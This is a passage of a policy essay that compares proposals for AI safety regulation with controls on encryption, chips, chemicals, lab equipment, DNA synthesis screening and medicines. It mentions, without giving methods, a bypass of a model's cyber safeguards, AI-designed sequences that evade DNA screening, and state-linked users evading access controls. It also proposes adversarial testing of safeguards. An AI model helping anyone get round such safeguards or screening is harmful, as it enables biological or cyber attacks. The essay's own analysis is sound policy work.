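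From January 2000, companies could export most consumer encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review by the government, except to a few embargoed countries. People who wanted to post free source code online only had to notify the authorities. Exporters did not have to show that criminals could not use their products, and criminals do use them. The government accepted this partly because foreign companies were already selling strong encryption and online commerce depended on it.

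### AI chips and model weights

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules again rely heavily on a measure of computing performance, but this time officials initially tightened the limit. After Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, the Commerce Department rewrote the rules in October 2023 to cover those too. In January 2026 it relaxed its position somewhat, agreeing to consider applications for chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter has to show, among other things, that the sale will not leave American customers short and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. Sales between American companies for use in the United States need no such licence.

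The government has been less consistent about model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, except those that anyone could download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying.

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company responded by switching off both models for everyone, so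 the export control in effect stopped domestic sales.

The order gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It called the problem narrow and said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

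For 18 days, two American models were subject to the default that supporters of affirmative safety want. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the concern was apparently cyberattacks, not biology.

### Is a language model like a calculator?

A calculator carries out steps that its user has already chosen. It can't supply the formula for a loan repayment, and if you use the wrong formula, you will get the wrong answer. A language model can suggest the formula, explain it and find your mistake. Ng's motors have the same limitation as calculators, since a motor can move part of a bomb but can't provide the knowledge needed to build the rest. When a lack of knowledge is what stops someone from doing harm, a language model is more like a tutor than a calculator or a motor.

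Textbooks and search engines also supply knowledge, and nobody makes a publisher prove that a microbiology textbook is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that information on creating pathogens is already easy to find online, and that the hard parts are later steps such as growing cells without killing them. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly argues that someone with the resources to buy all the equipment probably does not need a chatbot's instructions. Likewise, a supercomputer alone was not enough to simulate a nuclear explosion, because a country also needed data from real nuclear tests, which few countries had.

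But growing cells without killing them also depends partly on knowledge, and a textbook cannot explain why yesterday's attempt failed. The results of o3 in virology troubleshooting suggest that a model may be able to, although that test did not show that a beginner could carry out the model's advice in a laboratory.

The best way to tell whether an AI model is more like a calculator or a tutor is to measure how much more it helps people with practical laboratory work than textbooks and the internet do. A trial should include both novices and trained biologists, because a calculator mostly helps people who already know what they are doing, while a tutor can help those who don't.

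Suppose, with invented figures, that the model raised biologists' success rate from 60% to 75% but novices' only from 5% to 6%. It would be working much like a calculator. If it instead raised biologists' rate from 60% to 65% and novices' from 5% to 25%, it would be working like a tutor. The second result would be more worrying because there are far more novices than biologists.

If trials found little benefit over textbooks and search engines, it would be hard to justify asking more of AI developers than of publishers. If the benefit were large, the controls on fast computers would be a better comparison than the calculator. But those controls were meant to slow down foreign governments, and did not stop an American with bad intentions from buying a Power Mac.

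## Chemicals and laboratory glassware

Unlike the export controls on computers, chemical laws often apply to domestic buyers, and in Texas they extend to people who buy glass flasks. Chemicals are also hard to regulate because, as with AI models, the useful product and the dangerous one may be identical. Triethanolamine, for example, is both an ingredient in shampoo and a precursor, or starting material, for a type of mustard gas.

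### A ban on purposes and a list of substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, separates what it bans from what it monitors. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, which oversees it, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

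The rule covers chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists, such as chlorine, which water companies use to kill germs and armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Anyone who fills a shell with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. The condition about quantity also helps with proof, because inspectors cannot see intentions. A firm that holds 50 tonnes of a precursor and has no customers for anything made from it gives inspectors grounds for suspicion, whatever it says it intends.

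The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine which sites governments must declare and which ones international inspectors routinely visit. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* says the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes Schedule 1 chemicals as those that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have few peaceful uses. It says Schedule 2 chemicals have more commercial uses and Schedule 3 chemicals are widely used in industry.

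| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | A site must be declared above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saxitoxin | Calibrating tests for shellfish poison | 100 grams a year | Every declared site |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| 3 | Triethanolamine | Shampoo and household cleaners | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. *Thresholds*, a guide by India's treaty authority, NACWC, lists the inspection thresholds for the other two schedules. The UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the 30-tonne figure.

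A company that makes 10 tonnes of triethanolamine a year does not have to declare it. At 40 tonnes it must file a declaration, and at 250 tonnes it is also subject to inspection. According to guidance from the UK government (2016), inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities are consistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They do not ask the company to show that none of its customers could make mustard gas.

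Some plants have to make declarations even though they produce nothing on the schedules. OPCW sets the threshold at 200 tonnes a year of most organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of any that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. According to a US rule in the Federal Register (1999), the purpose is to identify plants that *could* make chemical weapons or their precursors. These factories are the treaty's nearest equivalent to a general-purpose AI model. Governments assume the factories have a dangerous capability, and ask the owners to declare what they are doing and let inspectors in.

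The schedules have two weaknesses. The larger thresholds, such as 30 tonnes, suit a treaty about national arsenals, but a terrorist would need far less. The lists are also slow to change. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), governments first amended the schedules in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The general purpose criterion already made that attack a use of chemical weapons, but no plant had to declare the chemical until it was on a schedule.

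### Selling a precursor in Texas

National and state laws cover smaller sales. Texas began regulating precursor chemicals in 1987 to keep them from illegal drug makers, and its rules set out what sellers and buyers each have to prove. One of the chemicals covered is ephedrine, which is a medicine, a raw material for methamphetamine, and the stimulant in the supplements that the FDA banned in 2004.

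The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Precursor Chemical Program* describes the state's permit system as it worked in 2009. Anyone who wanted to buy or sell ephedrine generally needed a free permit from the department. Businesses had to renew their permits every year, while someone making a single purchase for a legitimate purpose could apply for a one-time permit. Businesses also had to meet security and stock-record requirements and agree to inspections. The department could refuse a permit to a business that would not let its inspectors in.

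The distributor had seven days after each delivery to report it to the department, even if the customer was in another state, and kept its own record for at least two years. The department's staff entered the sales in a database for investigators.

The buyer therefore had to give an acceptable reason for wanting ephedrine, and the seller had to account for where it went. If the buyer lied, the seller could meet every requirement and still supply a drug laboratory. Texas tolerated that risk because the alternative was to ban all ephedrine sales. The state could also prosecute the buyer, since possessing a precursor with intent to make an illegal drug was a crime even with a permit.

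### The permit for flasks and pill presses

In 1989 the Texas legislature extended the permit to laboratory equipment. The law applied to any item "designed, made, or adapted" to manufacture illegal drugs, and listed many common in school laboratories, such as funnels and Erlenmeyer flasks. It also listed tableting machines, which vitamin companies and makers of counterfeit medicines both need to press powder into pills. The permit and the seven-day report worked the same way for all this equipment as for ephedrine.

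The state must justify any addition to the list, so a manufacturer does not have to show that a new kind of flask would be useless to illegal drug makers. Under Section 481.080 of the Texas Health and Safety Code, the department's director can add an item if there is evidence that illegal drug makers are using it and that this endangers the public. The director can also exempt an item that poses no such danger.

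The permit ended because of another rule about the burden of proof. Texas periodically reviews whether it still needs its agencies, and since 2013 the reviewers have had specific criteria for licensing programmes. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Department of Public Safety Staff Report* (2018) explains that in such a review the burden is on proving the need for the regulation. The reviewers decided that the permit had failed this test. They wrote that there was "nothing inherently dangerous about possessing an Erlenmeyer flask", that federal drug officials already regulated most of the same precursors, that anyone registered with those officials was exempt from the Texas rules, and that other laws already punished the conduct that mattered.

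The department issued 1,367 annual permits and 14 one-time permits in the 2017 fiscal year and carried out 56 inspections, but it had not taken action against a permit holder for a decade. The reviewers took this as a sign that permit holders were behaving responsibly. That reading is generous, because they also found that the department did not check its sales records for transactions that might be illegal, so it was unlikely to find any there.

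The legislature repealed the permit from 1 September 2019, but Texas Department of Public Safety's *86th Texas Legislature Repeals Requirement for a Permit* (2020) confirms that people must still keep records, report losses and thefts, and allow inspections. The Sunset Advisory Commission's summary of the outcome, *Department of Public Safety*, overstates the change by listing the regulation of precursor and equipment sales as discontinued.

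A Texan no longer needs the state's permission to buy a flask, but may still have to tell the seller what it is for. Under Section 481.080 of the Texas Health and Safety Code, as it stood in May 2025, a private customer must show photo identification, give their vehicle's registration number, sign for the item and provide "a complete description of how the apparatus is to be used." A business can send a letter of authorisation with its tax number and the same description. A seller who does not require these steps commits a felony under Section 481.138.

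### Security at chemical plants

Customer checks do not stop someone who steals a chemical. From 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme to prevent such thefts. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, says that about 45,000 American sites held hazardous chemicals in 2023, and that officials had classified some 3,200 of them as high-risk. The owner of a high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering matters such as fences, computer security and staff background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order improvements.

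The programme also compared the names of staff and visitors with the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. It checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or around $300,000 per match. It is hard to say whether that was good value, because being on a watchlist does not mean that someone was planning an attack, and nobody knows how many people the checks deterred from applying.

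The programme ended on 28 July 2023, when its legal authority expired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate was blocked two days before the deadline. Texas had reviewed its flask permit before repealing it, but Congress ended a much more important programme without deciding that it was unnecessary, because the law made expiry the default.

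More than three years later, there was still no mandatory replacement. Homeland Security can no longer make companies report their dangerous chemicals, accept inspections or carry out a security plan. It offers voluntary help, but the number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. GAO recommended that the department find a way for companies to voluntarily have staff checked against the watchlist, but the department rejected the idea. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed how the programme's end had affected security.

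### Could a model's answers go on a list?

These laws place duties on people who handle a named substance or object, including duties to act on signs of trouble, such as a theft or a customer who cannot explain an order. None of them makes a seller prove that misuse is impossible. Legislators might try to regulate a language model's answers in the same way.

The ban on purposes would carry over easily to AI. A person who makes a biological weapon has broken the law whether the instructions came from a model, a textbook or a colleague. But the ban mainly governs the user, and does not settle what the developer should have done beforehand.

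Dangerous model outputs are much harder to list than dangerous chemicals. A chemist can test a liquid to establish whether it is thiodiglycol. The schedules can also cover whole families of chemicals, including ones nobody has made yet, because a chemical formula can describe exactly which molecules belong. Some text can be checked against a list too, as when companies that make synthetic DNA compare an order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens. But a model writing in ordinary language can give the same advice in a thousand different wordings or spread it over 40 answers that each look harmless, so a list of forbidden texts would be useless.

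Legislators could list topics instead, such as methods for growing particular viruses. Developers would then need software to detect conversations on those topics, and it would sometimes make mistakes. Attackers could also learn from the list which topics experts consider most dangerous, so the published version might have to be fairly general.

Quantity limits would not work either. They make sense for triethanolamine because a shampoo company needs tonnes of it and a hairdresser needs a bottle, and because a large stock can do more harm than a small one, but one copy of a set of instructions is as dangerous as a thousand. A missing drum also leaves a gap in the stock records, while copying a file leaves the original in place. The closest equivalent to quantity in a chatbot's records is the number and pattern of one user's questions, which is the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor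 want companies to monitor.

AI developers could adopt the sellers' practice of questioning customers. A developer could answer general questions about a listed topic freely, but check a customer's identity and purpose before giving detailed laboratory help, and keep a record of what it provided. A university virologist could pass such a check in minutes. Students and amateurs would find it harder, and everyone would lose some privacy, since chatbot conversations reveal far more about a person than a record of buying glassware.

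Someone would also have to act on the records, and most warnings would be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask about listed topics in a year and ten of them intend harm. A filter that flags nine of those ten, along with 1% of everyone else, would produce about 10,000 false alarms. About one in 1,100 flagged people would intend harm. That rate would justify a closer look by the company's staff, but not reporting every flagged person to the police.

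Even a good list of topics would not tell a regulator which models are capable of giving dangerous help. A rule like the treaty's for unlisted chemicals could require developers to declare models that pass a capability threshold and to admit inspectors, without requiring them to prove the models harmless. Inspectors can return to a chemical plant every few years, and could do the same with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not with one that thousands of people have downloaded.

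## Laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA

A Texan who buys a glass flask may have to explain in writing what it is for. Federal law does not require such an explanation from an American who buys a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes or cells, as long as the tank stays in the country. The strict controls on biological equipment apply to exports, while the strict domestic controls apply to pathogens.

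### Instruments at the border

The Australia Group, an informal body of governments that first met in 1985, draws up lists of items that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is not based on a treaty, so members agree on the lists and enforce them through their own laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2024), which issues US export licences, lists 42 countries and the European Union as members. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, members are expected to refuse a licence when they are concerned an item might end up in a weapons programme.

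The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) sets a size or performance threshold for most of the equipment it covers. It includes fermenters that hold 20 litres or more and can grow microbes without releasing aerosols, laboratories built to the two highest levels of containment, and nucleic acid synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA, if they can produce strands of more than 500 letters. Smaller fermenters need no licence under the list, but the Group suggests that governments alert manufacturers to them, and especially to customers who order several at once.

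An earlier version of the Australia Group list had a higher limit for DNA synthesizers, covering only machines that made strands of more than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5%. The US, by contrast, relaxed its limit on fast computers, and governments may one day have to relax the limit on synthesizers too if synthesizers become as common.

BIS's *Part 742*, a section of the US export regulations, requires a licence to export equipment on the list to countries outside the Australia Group. A company in Boston that sells a 50-litre fermenter to a vaccine maker in Brazil needs a licence because Brazil is not a member. This requirement does not apply to sales to Japan, which is a member, or to sales within the United States, which are not exports.

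Officials decide each application by asking whether the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. They consider the stated use, the buyer's record, whether the buyer can store the equipment securely, the risk of diversion, and any assurances from the buyer or its government. The exporter supplies much of this evidence and cannot ship until officials decide. Because officials judge what a particular sale would do for a particular buyer, the exporter does not have to show that a fermenter is useless for making weapons. No exporter could show that, since fermenters are on the control list because they would be useful for this purpose. The officials' test is close to the idea of uplift, although they judge it from documents and intelligence instead of measuring it in a trial.

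A separate BIS rule requires a licence for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it is going to a biological weapons programme. None of the usual licence exceptions applies.

The controls also cover knowledge and software. The Australia Group counts instruction, training and consulting as "technical assistance", so an engineer who advised a foreign company on building large fermenters might need a licence even without shipping anything. In 2021, BIS added to its controls software that can design and build working genetic elements on a listed synthesizer. A language model can give advice similar to the engineer's, but the Group exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which probably account for most of what models have learned about biology.

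### Instruments that produce data

In January 2025, the US government began requiring licences to export two kinds of measuring instrument. BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers advanced flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells at once, and some mass spectrometers for studying proteins. A cytometer needs a licence if it has 26 or more detectors or is specially designed for spectral analysis.

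One of BIS's concerns was that "countries of concern" would use these instruments to produce large, high-quality biological datasets and then train AI systems on them for military purposes. Its examples were improving human performance, connecting brains to machines, making new materials and "possibly biological weapons". For a cytometer to contribute to a biological weapon in this way, someone would have to collect the data, train a useful model on it, and then turn the model's output into a working weapon. BIS did not cite a case of anyone doing all this.

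Under the rule, officials nevertheless start from a presumption of denial for China and several other destinations, so exporters are refused unless they can persuade officials otherwise. Close allies need no licence, and officials consider most other countries case by case. BIS expected about 1,170 more licences a year and 580 more hours of paperwork, or roughly half an hour per licence, which is trivial compared with losing a sale. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025) asked BIS to judge every application on its merits, arguing that the presumption would restrict sales that posed no significant risk.

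The rule still appears to be in force. President Trump froze many of his predecessor's pending regulations when he took office, but WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) reported that most of the last-minute export controls seemed to have avoided the freeze. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists the instrument rule and mentions no repeal. In April 2026, however, the official online regulations carried a note that editors could not insert the policy for judging applications on national security grounds, because the rule was written as a revision to a paragraph that did not exist.

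### Vetting the people who handle pathogens

Domestic controls on pathogens go back to a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misleading the supplier about his laboratory. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it added controls on possessing them.

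The select agent rules are binding and now cover around 60 pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to work with one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, write a security plan, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and admit inspectors. Everyone with access needs government approval, which follows an FBI background check and lasts at most three years. Most transfers between laboratories need approval in advance.

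Under these rules, the pathogen's danger is already settled. The laboratory and its staff must show that they are fit to hold it before they may have it. Some AI developers now use a similar arrangement, giving vetted biologists help that other users cannot get.

Vetting can fail to stop an attacker who has legitimate credentials. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring the case to trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the kind of credentials that vetting looks for.

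A fermenter can be easy to buy domestically partly because pathogens are controlled, and an attacker with nothing dangerous to grow has no use for one. Synthetic DNA weakens that protection because a company can make genetic material to order, so nobody has to take it from a registered laboratory. The select agent rules cover the genetic material of some viruses, but not most of the sequences a supplier might want to check.

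### How a DNA supplier checks an order

A researcher sends a genetic sequence to a supplier online and receives the DNA by post. According to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of a US Senate bill, some suppliers charge 7 to 9 cents per letter, so a gene of 1,000 letters can cost less than $100. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, considers access to synthetic DNA critical for turning any biological design into a physical agent. Suppliers are therefore in a useful position to stop someone from making a biological weapon, whether or not the person used AI to plan it.

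A careful supplier of synthetic DNA checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a biologist reviews the order, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones and many customers have good reasons to order the dangerous ones. Staff also verify the customer's identity and check that the order makes sense for their work. They can ask for more evidence, refuse the order or contact the authorities.

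The customer therefore has to give a believable account of the work, and the supplier has to make the checks. Neither has to prove that the DNA could never help anyone make a weapon.

Of the older tools, DNA synthesis is the closest parallel to an AI service. DNA synthesis companies and chatbot companies both receive individual requests from customers and can examine each one before deciding whether to fulfill it. A fermenter maker may never hear from a buyer again after selling a tank.

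### From advice to law

Leading suppliers began screening without any law to make them, and by 2023, Sandbrink writes, they were asking for a regulatory minimum. Governments have tried giving advice, attaching conditions to research grants and, most recently, proposing legal duties:

| Measure | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, October 2023 | Suppliers and synthesizer makers should screen orders and customers | Voluntary |
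| US framework, April 2024 | Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that declare they screen | Tied to public funding |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers should screen, and researchers should buy from those that do | Voluntary |
| US executive order, May 2025 | Officials must revise or replace the 2024 framework | Tied to public funding |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Suppliers must screen | Binding if adopted |
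| US Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | Suppliers and synthesizer makers must screen and accept audits | Binding if enacted |

The 2024 framework stemmed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Trump's May 2025 order still tied screening to research funding. It called for screening that outsiders could verify, and institutions that broke its terms could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials had 90 days to produce the new framework and missed the deadline.

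Conditions on funding apply directly only to publicly funded scientists, who are among the people least likely to be planning an attack. The conditions can still help indirectly, because a supplier that wants to sell to universities has to screen, and will probably screen its other customers too. But a supplier that does not need university business can ignore them, and an attacker needs only one such supplier. This is a good argument for a binding rule that covers every seller.

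The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January, would create one. It covers anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the regulations and would then maintain a list of "sequences of concern", to which it could quickly make provisional additions. Suppliers would have to check orders against the list and verify their customers. They would also report potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, which would look for customers splitting an order between companies.

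The bill includes measures to limit the burden on ordinary research. Universities and other institutions with good records could get a faster review, and suppliers could skip the customer check for products that are clearly harmless. Officials would have to review the regulations at least every two years.

Several of the companies that would have to comply support the bill. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among its backers, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American firms already meet its standards. A binding rule would mainly impose costs on their competitors that screen less. The rule may still be a good one, but these companies' support is weak evidence of what it would cost a small firm starting from nothing. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American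 Biotech*, describes screening as a rare issue on which both parties agree. However, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, recorded no action after its introduction as of 30 April.

### Perfect detection or a tested procedure?

In tests, screening software has missed some sequences it should catch, and researchers at six universities have warned that AI can produce sequences that evade it (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). No supplier could honestly claim to comply with a law that required it to catch every dangerous order.

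The Senate bill's requirements are more achievable. Auditors would review how a supplier handled its orders and customers, and testers would try at random intervals to get past its checks. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem or show that it complied after all. If it did neither, it could lose its certification, and a court could order it to stop the violation or pay up to $750,000. (The penalty clause needs correcting because it cites a paragraph on the grace period that does not exist.) A supplier would break the law by failing to run proper checks or leaving a known fault unrepaired, but not merely by failing to catch a single order.

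The bill does not say how many test orders a supplier may miss, and that number strongly affects which suppliers pass. Suppose testers send 100 disguised orders and a supplier must catch at least 95 to pass. A good supplier that catches 97% in the long run would pass about 92% of the time, while a poor one that catches 90% would pass about 6% of the time. If the testers required all 100, the good supplier would pass only about 5% of the time. Good suppliers would then usually fail because of a few chance misses, and the test would make it hard to tell them from poor ones.

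Suppliers may prepare for the tests instead of for attackers. The tests measure how well suppliers catch the kinds of order that testers have thought of, and an attacker may think of another. Changing the tests regularly would help. The bill also directs the government's standards institute to research software that predicts what a sequence does, which might catch dangerous orders that don't closely resemble anything on the list.

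### The same duty for an AI developer

A law based on this approach would require an AI developer to check requests for help in certain areas of biology, verify customers who want detailed help in those areas, and let outsiders test both checks without warning. A developer that failed a test would have a fixed time to repair its safeguards. It would face penalties for missing that deadline or for not running the checks at all, but not for every dangerous answer that got through. Federally funded laboratories could buy AI services only from developers that passed.

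This is much less than affirmative safety would require. The developer would have to show that its safeguards caught a stated share of the test requests, which it can measure. It would not have to know the chance of an attack, let alone show that it was below 1 in 100,000. The government would have to decide which areas of biology to cover and what share was good enough.

Some of the details would be harder to apply to AI. A DNA order takes time to make and deliver, so a biologist can examine a doubtful one before it ships, whereas chatbot users expect an answer in seconds. An AI developer would have to let software decide or make some users wait. DNA suppliers also sell mostly to institutions, which are easier to check than the general public. The bill's exemption for clearly harmless products would have to cover the great majority of chatbot conversations.

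Checks on customers are also less reliable when the customer's own institution can't be trusted. A letter from a real laboratory would not show that a customer was legitimate if the laboratory worked for a hostile government. In September 2026, according to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved researchers seeking help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic did not consider the cases evidence that its models were already giving real help towards a biological threat. But it concluded that research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evaded its access controls, and that developers would need information about accounts and institutions to tell whether a user was legitimate.

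Desktop synthesizers pose another problem because their owners can make DNA without placing an order. The Senate bill therefore makes the manufacturer responsible for screening as well. A developer that lets people download its model has a similar problem, but software protections are easier to remove than ones built into a machine.

The two kinds of screening would also support each other. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend work on DNA screening alongside uplift studies and model safeguards, in a statement of research priorities agreed after a meeting in Singapore. If every supplier screened well, a chatbot's advice would be less useful to someone who could not get the DNA, so the model's marginal risk would fall. An AI developer could fairly cite this in its defence, but only once screening was universal and only for attacks that depend on buying synthetic DNA.

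## Medicines, a regime where the maker must prove its case

Medicine makers must prove that their products are safe before anyone can buy them, which the rules for computers, chemicals, fermenters and synthetic DNA do not require of manufacturers. People who want the same for AI often cite the rules for medicines. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said in a 2026 podcast that convincing the FDA takes "about a billion dollars worth of work", and that this seemed "the very least we should have for AI", according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. In May, Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had suggested releasing new models only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The executive order that Trump signed in June ruled this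 out, according to Just Security.

Hassett's phrase misdescribes what the FDA does. A company that wants to sell a drug has to prove a lot about it, but not that it is harmless.

### How the burden moved to the maker

Under the first federal drug law, from 1906, companies could sell a medicine without giving the government any information about it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that to get a bad product off the market, officials had to prove that its label was false and, if the false claim was about curing a disease, that the seller intended to defraud people. A former shirt salesman sold a horsetail extract called Banbar as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with him.

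In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. However, if the FDA did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically, so the default still favoured the company.

That default almost let thalidomide into the United States. The drug, a sleeping pill, caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the American application, kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. In 1962, Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug and to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works for its intended use.

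The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks. Many cancer drugs damage healthy cells, and the FDA approves them because untreated cancer is usually worse. It would reject a headache pill with the same side effects. Trials miss some risks, so companies must report serious side effects after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can change the label or, in rare cases, have the drug withdrawn.

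Affirmative safety, as Wasil and colleagues propose it, would set developers a fixed limit on the risk of a biological attack, whatever the model's benefits. An "FDA for AI" that worked like the real FDA would weigh those benefits, so it could accept a higher risk from a model that greatly sped up vaccine research than from one that mostly wrote advertisements.

### Testing a drug for misuse

Most of a drug review is about patients who take the medicine as directed. A smaller part is about people who take it to get high. That part is the better comparison with biological weapons, because in both cases the danger comes from someone deliberately misusing a useful product.

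If a new drug has the potential for abuse, the company must submit an analysis of all the relevant evidence. Under FDA guidance from 2017, this evidence includes the drug's chemistry, its effects on animals and people, and any reports of abuse from sources such as police forces and poison centres. In some of the human studies, experienced recreational drug users take the new drug, a placebo and a drug that such users are known to like, without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each.

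The company also proposes how strictly the government should control the drug. A high potential for abuse does not prevent approval. Fentanyl, for example, is legal in American hospitals under tight rules on prescribing and storage. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a dangerous capability likewise leads to stronger safeguards instead of a ban.

A company that wants to label an opioid painkiller "abuse-deterrent" needs more evidence. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), which is guidance and not binding, applies the term to properties "shown to meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse." An opioid that works for a patient will also work for somebody else, so the agency expects that there may always be some abuse. It recommends four kinds of study, each with a rough equivalent in AI:

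| Study of an opioid | What it measures | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tampering | How much effort it takes to defeat the tablet's protections | Specialists attack the safeguards |
| Drug levels in the blood | How much opioid a tampered tablet delivers, and how fast | Experts grade the help that gets past the safeguards |
| Trials with recreational users | How much people like the tampered drug | People try a task with the protected model |
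| Studies after sale | Whether real abuse falls | Investigators track real misuse |

Testers in the first kind of study are supposed to keep going until they get past the drug's protections against abuse. The FDA suggests that it may be useful to ask people who abuse opioids how they would do this. The result is an estimate of the effort an abuser would need, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. An AI developer could similarly report how many hours specialists needed to get past its safeguards and how much expertise it took.

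The agency also says a company can generally establish deterrence only by comparing its product with another. If similar products with abuse-deterrent labels are already on sale, the company should use one of those as the comparison, so the test gets harder as the products on sale improve. By contrast, comparing a new AI model with last year's models makes its test easier.

### What happened after OxyContin changed

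OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over about 12 hours. People who crushed the original tablet could get the whole dose at once. The drug's first label nevertheless included the statement that slow absorption was "believed to reduce" the potential for abuse. Purdue had no good studies to support this, and the FDA had the statement removed in 2001.

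In August 2010, Purdue replaced the tablet with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. The old version disappeared from pharmacies almost immediately, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute, so researchers could compare abuse before and after the change. In 2013 the FDA allowed Purdue to state on the label that the new tablet's properties should make it hard to inject and reduce snorting. The agency also required studies of the tablet's effects in practice.

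In the two years after the change, reports of OxyContin abuse to American poison centres fell by 36% compared with the year before it. But reports about other oxycodone tablets rose by 20%, and those about heroin rose by 42%. As early as 2012, Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Formulation Has Addicts Switching To Heroin* described survey evidence that some people dependent on opioids had switched drugs.

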